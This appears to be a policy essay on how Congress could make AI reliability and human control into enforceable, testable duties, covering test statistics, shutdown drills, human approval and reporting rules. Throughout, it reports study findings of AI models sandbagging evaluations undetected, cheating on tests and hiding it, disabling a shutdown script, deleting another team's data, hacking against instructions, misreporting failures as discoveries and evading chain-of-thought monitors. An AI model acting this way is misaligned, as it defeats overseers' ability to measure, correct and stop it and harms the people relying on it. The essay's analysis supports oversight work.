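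More realistic tests reduce this problem. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A test based on real work is presumably harder for a model to recognise than an invented puzzle, so this comparison deserves more weight than a score on a standard test. The result still depends on the monitors catching misbehaviour, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought.

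The hardest problem is deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could do badly on an evaluation on purpose without its monitors catching it. OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring in most of these tests, so the results don't show whether it would sandbag unprompted.

Even slight hidden underperformance could change the result of a regulatory test. If a law required extra safeguards for any model that completed at least 15% of a set of hacking tasks, the safeguards would not apply to a model that could complete 16% but completed only 10% in the test. The low score would look like good news, so the developer would have little reason to question it.

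Regulators could require testers to run the same tasks under several descriptions, some presenting the work as a safety test and others as ordinary paid work, and to report any difference in scores. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the lower score and test again. This method would miss a model that held back equally under every description, so testers would also need to compare its results with those of earlier versions and with its performance in actual use.

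## Turning "reliable" into a standard that can be checked

A law that requires tests also has to specify what result is good enough. If Congress required only that frontier models be "reliable", each developer could choose a definition that its model already met, and a judge would have little basis for rejecting that definition. To make "reliable" enforceable, the law has to settle five points. The table applies them to a chatbot that answers questions from a pharmacy's customers.

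| Point | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer adults' questions about doses of the 500 medicines the pharmacy sells most |
| Conditions | Questions as real customers type them, misspellings included, with the product's normal settings |
| Failure | Any answer that gives a dose outside the approved label |
| Tolerated rate | At most 1 failure in 10,000 answers |
| Confidence | 95%, so a chatbot worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing |

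Failure is often the hardest point to define. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's Astra model play chess and told it the games were an evaluation of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine, a program that plays better than any human, in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang added a definition limiting "your own ability" to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five games. Under the original wording, a developer could argue that a model trained to use tools had done nothing wrong by using the engine, but that argument is a much weaker defence of not disclosing it.

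The definition also has to cover damage outside the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Under a rule that checked only whether the agent freed the space, this would count as a success.

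Small changes in the conditions can alter the result just as much. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test. The agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Of the 68 agents given no other information, 4 cheated, compared with 30 of the 68 that also read a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. If a regulator wrote "under normal conditions", the developer could choose between those two results.

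### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model fails each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent, so one result does not affect the chance of another. The chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need so many clean runs that a model failing at that rate would produce them only 5% of the time:

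(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if a model has no failures in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. The rule is a poor approximation for very small samples, which need the exact formula. By that formula, Hoang's five games without the engine are consistent with a model that would use it up to 45% of the time.

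A model that handled 10 million tasks a day and barely met the limit of 1 failure in 10,000 would fail 1,000 times a day. That might be acceptable for badly formatted spreadsheets, but not for wrong doses. Reducing this to ten failures a day would require a limit of 1 in a million, which takes 3 million runs without a failure to show. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer, checking the 30,000 answers needed for the first limit takes 1,000 hours. Checking 3 million takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work.

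A rule that allows no failures will also reject some good models. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs. Its developer would reasonably want a second try. But a model at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on each try, so in 14 tries it would probably pass at least once. A fairer rule would count every try and let the developer make up for a failure with more runs. With one failure, about 47,000 runs in total would support the same limit.

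Testers also have to notice the failures. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. When NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, looked for cheating in old test records, its staff confirmed each reported case by hand but warned that their tool might have missed others. If testers catch only 60% of failures, 30,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 6,000. Efroni's remedy is to build known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This works well for the planted loopholes, but an agent may find others.

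### Why repeated runs prove less than they seem to

Testers could produce 30,000 runs by repeating 25 scenarios 1,200 times each, but they would learn very little about how the model handles other scenarios. Even if the 25 were a random sample of the model's work and it never failed in any of them, it could still fail in as many as 11% of other situations. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a thousand copies may all misread the same drug label, whereas a thousand pharmacists would make scattered mistakes.

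Agents that work together can also pick up cheating from one another. In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) still cheated.

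This can make a large test much weaker evidence than its size suggests. Suppose testers run 300 teams of 100 agents and see no cheating. If one cheat would have spread through a whole team, the test is closer to 300 independent trials than 30,000, and the upper limit on the chance of a team going wrong is 1%.

Vaid's rates would be a bad basis for a numerical limit. He planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Results also varied widely between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But the study does support a rule that testers should examine agents in teams if the developer sells them to work in teams.

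Conditions also change after release, as developers update models and customers find new uses for them. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra did better than its predecessor, Sol. But in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol in simulated security tests. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so its result shows what the model attempts, not necessarily what a customer would see. Still, a regulator who approved Astra because Sol had passed, or approved it for security work because it did well at coding, would have relied on the wrong evidence.

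Reports from users can reveal new kinds of failure, but they rarely give a failure rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. If those came from 10 million tasks, the rate would be about 1 in 2,800, and if they came from 10 billion, it would be about 1 in 2.8 million. To calculate a failure rate after release, a regulator needs the developer to check a random sample of real tasks and disclose how many it checked.

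### What current measurements could support

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, is the broadest public comparison of cheating by AI agents. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

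A gap that large would justify a closer look at the worst models, but the tracker could not support a legal limit of, say, 5%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true score could be on either side of that limit. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to developers, and in 2024 its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board of OpenAI, whose models took the top four places. That is not evidence of bias, and Gray Swan has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but Congress would need stricter rules about such ties before giving the scores legal force.

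AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 11.4% for GPT-5.5. With that many runs, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the test can't establish which of those two models cheats less. AISI found no link between cheating and capability and suspects training methods, according to CyberScoop. If that is right, a regulator can't assume that a more capable model will cheat less.

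The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its October results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

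These figures are easy to misuse because they leave out the questions a model gets right. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, so it gives a wrong answer to 5.9% of all questions. Another answers 40% correctly and guesses on only 10% of the rest, so it gives a wrong answer to 6%. A limit on the guessing rate would ban the model that makes slightly fewer errors. Congress could reasonably require developers to publish both the guessing rate and the share of all questions answered wrongly. For a product that answers factual questions, the legal limit should apply to the second figure. Neither figure would help much in judging an agent that sends emails or changes files.

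The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and human graders apply the standards they would use for an employee. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two best models met 65% of those standards on average. The article stresses that this still counts as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work had it come from an employee. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was studying.

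Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six reached the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A regulator who judged reliability by that index would have rated them about equal.

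How graders award credit also matters. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* counts a freelance project as a success only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The best model, Fable 5, met this standard on 15.8% of projects. The tasks and models differ from Epoch's, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, partial credit can make unusable work look nearly adequate. Epoch's method would suit a federal agency that buys AI, because the agency knows its own tasks and can list the errors it will not accept. A national limit, however, needs a wider range of tasks than one research group can supply.

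### Developers who train to the test

A score with legal consequences gives developers a strong reason to improve the score itself. Training on the tested tasks is harmless if they cover the whole job, but they rarely do. Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations, tested models on a public benchmark of office work and on its own unpublished, extended version. Fable 5's score fell from 78.6% on the public version to 65.3% on the private one, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 85.2% to 57.8%. Of the top five models on Mercor's list, Fable 5 had the lowest public score and the highest private one.

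Mercor's extension may be harder, which would explain why every score fell, but that would not explain as easily why Fable 5 moved from last to first. Training to the public test is a plausible reason for the change in rank, though Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are not enough.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and a regulator could do the same. But a company that fails a secret test cannot check whether the test was fair. The regulator could publish the grading method and some sample tasks beforehand, use new tasks each time, and release them afterwards so that a company could challenge its result. New tasks would not help with a model that can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then, so the regulator would still need some evidence from ordinary use.

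### Limits, processes and safety cases

A numerical limit is the easiest kind of rule to enforce, if the law has settled the five points. It suits narrow products such as the dosing chatbot. For a general-purpose model, a regulator would need either thousands of limits or one average that could hide a dangerous weakness.

A process rule specifies the work a developer must do, but not what that work must achieve. The best-known American example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency published in January 2023 for voluntary use. It divides the work into four functions: "govern" (assigning responsibility for risks), "map" (working out where people will use a system and whom it could harm), "measure" (testing and tracking those risks) and "manage" (deciding which risks to reduce and how).

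A developer can apply this process to a model that did not exist when NIST wrote the framework. But NIST deliberately left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. If Congress made the framework mandatory, the pharmacy could follow every step, find that its chatbot gets one answer in fifty wrong, record the error rate and keep the chatbot running.

State laws on frontier models mostly regulate process too. CSIS found that they commonly require developers to write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. It also found that modest bills, which mirror what the industry already does, became law while the most burdensome ones failed. Matching existing practice makes process rules easier to pass, but also less likely to change what the leading companies do.

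A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a developer arguing that its agent will not damage a hospital's records would have to show that the agent can write only to a copy, that a nurse approves each change, and that the hospital can restore the original. A regulator can challenge any of these claims. Safety cases suit systems whose safety depends on their surroundings as well as on the model. The developer in this example does not need 30,000 runs to prove that the agent has no permission to write to the original.

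The weakness of a safety case is that a company can start by assuming its system is safe. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record of service. A safety case is therefore useful only if someone with enough skill and independence tries to prove it wrong.

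### The comparison with aviation

US aviation rules combine numbers, processes and written arguments. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through flight testing would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup pump has the same rate, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

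Software does not wear out like a pump, so the FAA relies on the process used to develop it. Manufacturers generally follow DO-178C, an industry standard that requires more checks when a software failure would have worse effects. They must also explain to the FAA how the design meets the safety rules. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report faults and the FAA can order repairs or ground the fleet.

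Much of this does not transfer to frontier models. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a second copy of a model is a poor backup because it will often make the same mistake. DO-178C has engineers trace code back to written requirements, which they cannot do with a model's billions of learned numbers. A general-purpose model has no equivalent of an airliner's fixed limits on speed and altitude, because it has to deal with whatever its users type. Spending years on certification is practical for an aircraft design that will fly for thirty years, but not for a model that its developer may replace within months.

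Even aviation's safety calculations depend on assumptions that can be wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots of the 737 MAX would respond quickly and correctly if an automatic flight-control system misfired. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes involving that system killed 346 people. AI regulators can still borrow aviation's practice of demanding stronger evidence where a failure would do more harm. An agent that drafts memos might need only a documented test, while one that controls a chemical plant would need a safety case and strict limits on what it can do.

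### Government standards or company standards

The bills in Congress differ on who would decide how much failure to tolerate. SAFE would give that decision to the government, according to Hashim and colleagues, while the revised FRONTIER Act would largely leave it to each developer's safety framework. Suppose one developer's framework tolerates an unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 agent tasks, and another's in 1 of every 100,000. If each company's agents performed 10 million tasks a day, the first company's could take up to 10,000 unauthorised actions a day and the second's up to 100, and both companies would still be following their frameworks.

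The coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted the government to set the standards and argued that transparency would fall short without them. A reasonable defence of FRONTIER's approach is that the science is still too weak to support such standards. If the best public test cannot distinguish a model that cheats in 2% of runs from one that cheats in 7%, an official who sets a limit of 5% is partly guessing, and companies may spend years meeting a badly chosen number.

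That seems to me a good reason to keep numbers out of the statute, but a weak reason to let each company choose its own. A regulator with SAFE's powers could first make every developer measure the same failures in the same way and submit a safety case for its riskiest uses. It could then add numerical limits for failures that testers can clearly define and detect. For example, it might begin with a limit of 1 unauthorised action in 1,000 agent tasks and lower it as testing improves. Testers could check that first limit with about 3,000 independent runs in which no unauthorised action occurs.

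## Turning "under human control" into duties

Human control of an AI system depends not only on the model but also on who is on duty, what the system can reach, and whether anyone reads the alerts. Testers can measure how often a model fails, but they can't measure control by examining the model alone. A law therefore has to break control into duties that an inspector can check separately.

| Duty | What a law could require | Evidence of compliance |
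|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop | A named person, on duty at all hours, may halt any system without asking permission | Duty rosters, written authority, and records of past halts |
| Tested shutdown | Staff can halt every copy of a model within a set time | Results of timed, unannounced drills |
| Limits on reach | Each agent can use only the systems and data its task needs | Lists of permissions, and results of attempts to get past them |
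| Approval | A person approves listed kinds of action before an agent takes them | Approval logs, and the share of planted harmful requests that reviewers refuse |
| Records | The company keeps an account of each action that the agent cannot alter | An inspector picks an old action and the company reconstructs it |
| Limits on automated research | People keep making the main decisions when AI systems help build new ones | Computing logs showing which models worked on which projects |

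### Stopping a system

In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software incorrectly and began flooding the stock market with unintended orders. Its staff took about 45 minutes to stop the orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that an automated system had sent employees 97 emails mentioning the fault before trading opened, but nobody had acted on them. Engineers looking for the cause then made the problem worse by removing working software.

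Knight's staff would have done better to halt everything before looking for the cause, but someone must have clear authority to order a halt. At a developer that earns $50 million a week from a model, a halt costs about $7 million a day, and an engineer working alone at night will hesitate. The law should let that engineer halt the model without an executive's consent and protect them if the alarm proves false. Records of past halts help show whether staff feel able to use this authority. If nobody has halted anything in two years, an inspector should ask the duty staff whether they ever saw a reason to but were afraid to act.

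In a shutdown drill, staff must stop every running copy of the model, cancel the jobs those copies have scheduled, and revoke the passwords that would let programs the copies wrote keep running without them. Speed matters a great deal, because agents that take a million actions a day would take about 7,000 more during a ten-minute shutdown and 250,000 during a six-hour one.

The company should run some shutdown drills while the model is working on a task, because the model may interfere. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 model had disabled a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, even though the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. That model is old now, but the result still shows why the switch must run on a system the model can't change.

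Stopping an AI agent can also do damage. A utility that halts the agent balancing its grid needs people who can take over, so its drill should have them run the grid by hand for a few hours. A drill that only checks whether the agent stops would miss the worst failure, which is that the staff can't run the grid without it.

### Limits on what a system may reach

The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were violating their supervisors' instructions, and they acknowledged this to one another. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand of them took part, looking for answers to their assignment, and that they tried to hide the cheating.

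A law should give developers little credit for instructions to an agent and much more for technical limits on what it can do. An agent that has no password for a payroll database can't change anyone's salary unless it finds a flaw or steals a password. Developers can also issue passwords that expire after an hour, or give an agent a copy of a file instead of the original. An inspector could check these limits by comparing an agent's permissions with its task and having skilled testers try to bypass the limits. Developers would have to accept that some tasks will fail because the agent lacks access it turns out to need.

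Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and they would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules. A regulator could test the second requirement by giving an agent 1,000 tasks that it can finish only by breaking a restriction, and counting how often it does so. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, however, and a revised version is meant to guide development only from 2027.

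OpenAI's position is harder to turn into a test. According to Hashim and colleagues, its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", an aim almost nobody would disagree with. A legislator could make this position more useful by asking OpenAI which of the duties in the table it would accept as law, and with what time limits.

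### Approval by people

Nobody can approve everything a large group of agents does. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its software sends the riskiest 0.5% to people, who spend two minutes on each:

1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000 reviews a day

5,000 × 2 minutes = 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours

That is a day's work for 21 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. If the agents also run on weekends and each reviewer works a 40-hour week, the company needs 30 reviewers. A frontier developer can easily afford this. Reviewing 5% of actions would take about 210 people a day, and reviewing all of them would take more than 4,000.

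These reviewers may miss many harmful actions, because people are bad at spotting rare problems. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a simplified version of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

People also tend to defer to a machine's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced rated about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Reviewing an agent's request to change a database is a different task from reading a scan, so policymakers should not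 copy these percentages into a rule. But the reviewers' situation is similar, or perhaps worse, because an agent can write a persuasive explanation of why its request is safe.

Suppose 100 of the company's million daily actions are harmful, and its software flags 50 of those 100 for review. Only one in a hundred of the requests that reviewers see is then harmful. If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful requests, they stop 35 and approve 15. The other 50 never reach them, so 65 harmful actions go ahead every day, even though the company can truthfully report that people review its riskiest actions.

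A company can measure and reduce this weakness by planting harmful requests that the system will not carry out. Similarly, the Transportation Security Administration's X-ray software adds images of weapons to the bag scans its officers review. Planting 250 requests a day would add about eight hours of work, or one more reviewer. It would also raise the share of harmful requests to nearly 6%, which should help reviewers stay alert. The company could also check the software by having people examine a random sample of the actions it let through.

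Without such a measurement, a legal phrase like "meaningful human oversight" could backfire. The July FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) counts certain cyberattacks as catastrophic if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". If a tired reviewer approved an agent's request without realizing it was an attack, the company could argue that a person had overseen the action, so this part of the definition did not apply. The attack might still fall under another part, which covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A better definition would require reviewers to have enough information, time and authority to refuse, and to catch a minimum share of planted requests.

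AI reviewers could do some of the work. In Vaid's experiments, one rejected nearly every cheat, far more than most people would at the end of a long shift. But those cheats were all of one kind, and an AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots. It seems sensible to let AI reviewers refuse requests by themselves but still require a person to approve actions that could do serious and irreversible harm.

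### Records, and what monitors can still see

Keeping the required records is fairly cheap. If each action's record takes 10 kilobytes, a million actions a day produce 10 gigabytes, and a year's records fit on one ordinary disk. The company has to store the records where the agent cannot edit them, and should limit who can read them because they will contain customers' private information. An inspector could pick an action from three months earlier and give the company a day to show what the agent did, which permissions it used and who approved it.

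Recording why an agent acted is harder. Developers have relied heavily on the chain of thought, the model's visible reasoning, because a monitor can sometimes find a plan there before the model carries it out. This method is getting weaker. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

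Better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is a likely cause. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If pretraining is the cause, the problem will probably grow as developers build better models, even if nobody tries to hide anything. A law requiring developers to save and monitor the chain of thought would still be worthwhile, but Congress shouldn't treat a clean record as proof that a model had no harmful plan. Congress could also require developers to measure what share of planted misbehaviour their monitors catch in each new model, and to tighten permissions or add approvals when that share falls.

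### SAFE's clauses on oversight and pace

Keeping control is especially difficult in AI research, because mistakes made there can carry over into later models. The research is also speeding up. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Models cannot yet build their successors without people, but Dario Amodei says they could become able to "in the near future".

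Hashim and colleagues write that the SAFE draft is the first bill to address this directly. It would let CAISI require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could also require them to specify, and keep to, limits on either how fast capabilities grow or "inputs to the development of frontier models". Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

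The oversight clause could do that by itself, depending on the level CAISI chose. At a strict level, a researcher would have to understand and approve every experiment. If a developer's agents proposed 2,000 experiments a day and each took ten minutes to understand, reviewing them would occupy about 42 people full time. At a looser level, people would approve only the large training runs and changes to the safeguards, which might take a few hours a week. If the rule only required a manager to read a weekly summary, nearly all the research could run without human approval. The word "meaningful" should exclude this, but the clause would be stronger if the law required CAISI to publish the levels and test whether people understood the experiments they approved.

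A limit on capability growth is closest to what the sponsors seem to want, but it is hard to apply before training. Suppose CAISI used an index of test scores and allowed a rise of one point a month. A developer whose new model scored eight points above the last one would have to leave eight months between them. But the developer would learn the score only after training, and would have a strong reason to test the model badly. A model that deliberately underperformed on the tests would make the limit even less reliable.

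Inputs are easier to measure in advance, because a developer knows how many chips it plans to use and an inspector can check the figure against cloud bills and electricity meters. But developers can get more from the same inputs. If help from AI let researchers make the same progress with half the computing power, a rule that halved their computing power would only return them to their earlier pace. CAISI would therefore need to treat the work of AI agents as an input too, for example by limiting the hours they spend on capability research.

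As worded, the draft also has developers specify the bounds, so the statute should make clear that CAISI can reject a bound that is too loose. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised a law under which Americans' safety "never depends on a company's promise", but a limit that a company wrote for itself and no official could change would be close to such a promise.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

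A simpler rule would make a developer wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic said on 30 November that it would wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone. If a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait takes up about 12% of the cycle, and a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up half to three quarters.

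Research would be delayed less than those shares suggest, because the developer could keep using its previous model. Anthropic also lets the new model do safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That exception makes sense because the company needs the model's help to find flaws, but it is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully will often make it a better researcher too. Inspectors would need computing logs that tie each use of the model to a project, and enough expertise to tell whether a "safety" project was really about capabilities.

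The rule also needs a threshold. Parekh describes Amodei's proposal as covering a "significantly more capable" model. If that meant five points on some index, a developer could release a series of models that each gained four points and never wait. Congress could close this loophole by measuring each model against the last one that went through a waiting period.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits as one of five principles for a law. According to Parekh, another principle, pacing, would use capability thresholds to stop developers from training or deploying a model whose safety and security had not kept up. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable.

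Anthropic's choice is a good argument for legislation. Its chief executive thinks the law should require a wait of at least 60 days, yet the company has adopted less than a quarter of that. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, and a rule for every American developer would remove most of that disadvantage. Anthropic also calls its voluntary steps experiments, so it could end them whenever they became too expensive.

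Foreign rivals would not have to wait. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, who would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. That seems right, but a US slowdown would do little to slow the progress Chinese developers make by themselves.

### Prohibiting instead of supervising

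The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. It would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligent AI. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

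*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, counts a system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it is able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. A person who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

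The case for a ban is that supervision might fail when people need it most. A regulator can learn from a faulty chatbot and write a better rule, but there might be no second chance with a system that could escape every human control. Sanders and Casar see no reason to take that risk. A ban also means that nobody has to decide how much oversight of such a system would be enough.

But Reason points out that the bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits, and a system with any one of them would be banned. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can already do both.

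Reason's objection is correct on this point. By the sponsors' own description, the bill would prohibit models that companies now sell, and it covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys one. A hospital that had downloaded a model to find flaws in its own network could be breaking the law. The bill's main definition of superintelligence is also open to dispute. A prosecutor could point to mathematical problems that AI has solved and people could not, while the defence could cite Epoch's finding that no model met its standard for employees.

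The sponsors might defend the broad definition by saying they want to stop today's frontier development. That is a fair reason to use it for the pause, but not for the permanent ban. If the prohibition on precursor traits outlasted the pause, the new department could approve a model that the same law made it a crime to possess.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Such a bill would work better if it prohibited conduct rather than a capability. For example, it could forbid developers from letting AI systems choose, run and approve changes to a frontier model without a person's informed consent at each stage. A company could then keep a model capable of doing AI research by itself, as long as the company did not use it that way. This would be close to what CAISI could require under SAFE's oversight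 clause, but Congress would make the decision and a later CAISI director could not relax it.

### When the technical means are incomplete

Developers can meet several of these duties now, because they know how to appoint a duty officer, run a drill, restrict passwords and keep a log. But they cannot ensure that a monitor catches a capable model's hidden plan, and the AISI findings suggest that this is getting harder. Congress could address this problem in two ways.

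Federal policy could require developers to meet a safety standard even if that delays their work. A rule could bar a developer from letting AI agents run its research unless its monitors caught, say, 99% of planted sabotage. The ban would hold even if no developer could meet the standard. Congress took a similar approach in 1970, when it ordered carmakers to cut their main pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, before they had a practical way to do it. The carmakers won extensions, but most 1975 models had catalytic converters. This approach gives companies a strong reason to solve the problem, but it could hold back useful products for years if the problem turned out to be much harder than cleaning exhaust.

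Congress could instead require the best available practice, meaning that developers would have to use the strongest monitoring that any of them had shown to work, and adopt better methods as they appeared. This would allow research to continue, and small developers could learn what to do from the leaders. But a developer could follow the best practice in the industry and still miss most of what its agents hid. The leaders would also have a reason to keep better methods secret, since publishing them would raise the legal minimum for everyone.

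The choice between requiring the best available monitoring and requiring the outcome should depend on whether people could repair the damage. For an agent that edits documents, the best available monitoring is probably enough, because someone can restore an earlier copy. The case for requiring the outcome is much stronger for fully automated AI research, since an unnoticed flaw could pass into every later model, including those used as monitors. The developer could still do the research with people approving the main steps, so waiting to automate it fully would slow progress rather than stop it.

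## Requiring developers to report plans, results and incidents

Companies usually don't share their drills, logs and test results unless a law requires it. The early-warning system that the White House task force is building depends on companies choosing to use it. Together, the state laws and federal bills provide for five kinds of report.

| Report | Who makes it | Who reads it | What readers can do with it |
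|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone | Compare the company's conduct with its plan |
| Model report | Any developer releasing a frontier model | Customers, researchers, rivals | Decide whether and how to use the model |
| Internal-use summary | Large developers | A few officials | Learn about risks from models that the public hasn't seen |
| Incident report | Any frontier developer | Officials, sometimes the police | Warn others and look for patterns |
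| Employee disclosure | Staff | Attorneys general, federal officials, managers | Learn what the company left out |

### Plans, model reports and internal use

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires large developers in California to publish a safety framework and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can seek a fine if a developer doesn't follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also to make vague ones, because a promise to take shutdown seriously is much harder to break than a promise to halt any agent within ten minutes. The July FRONTIER Act would limit this problem by having a regulator set the minimum that a framework must contain.

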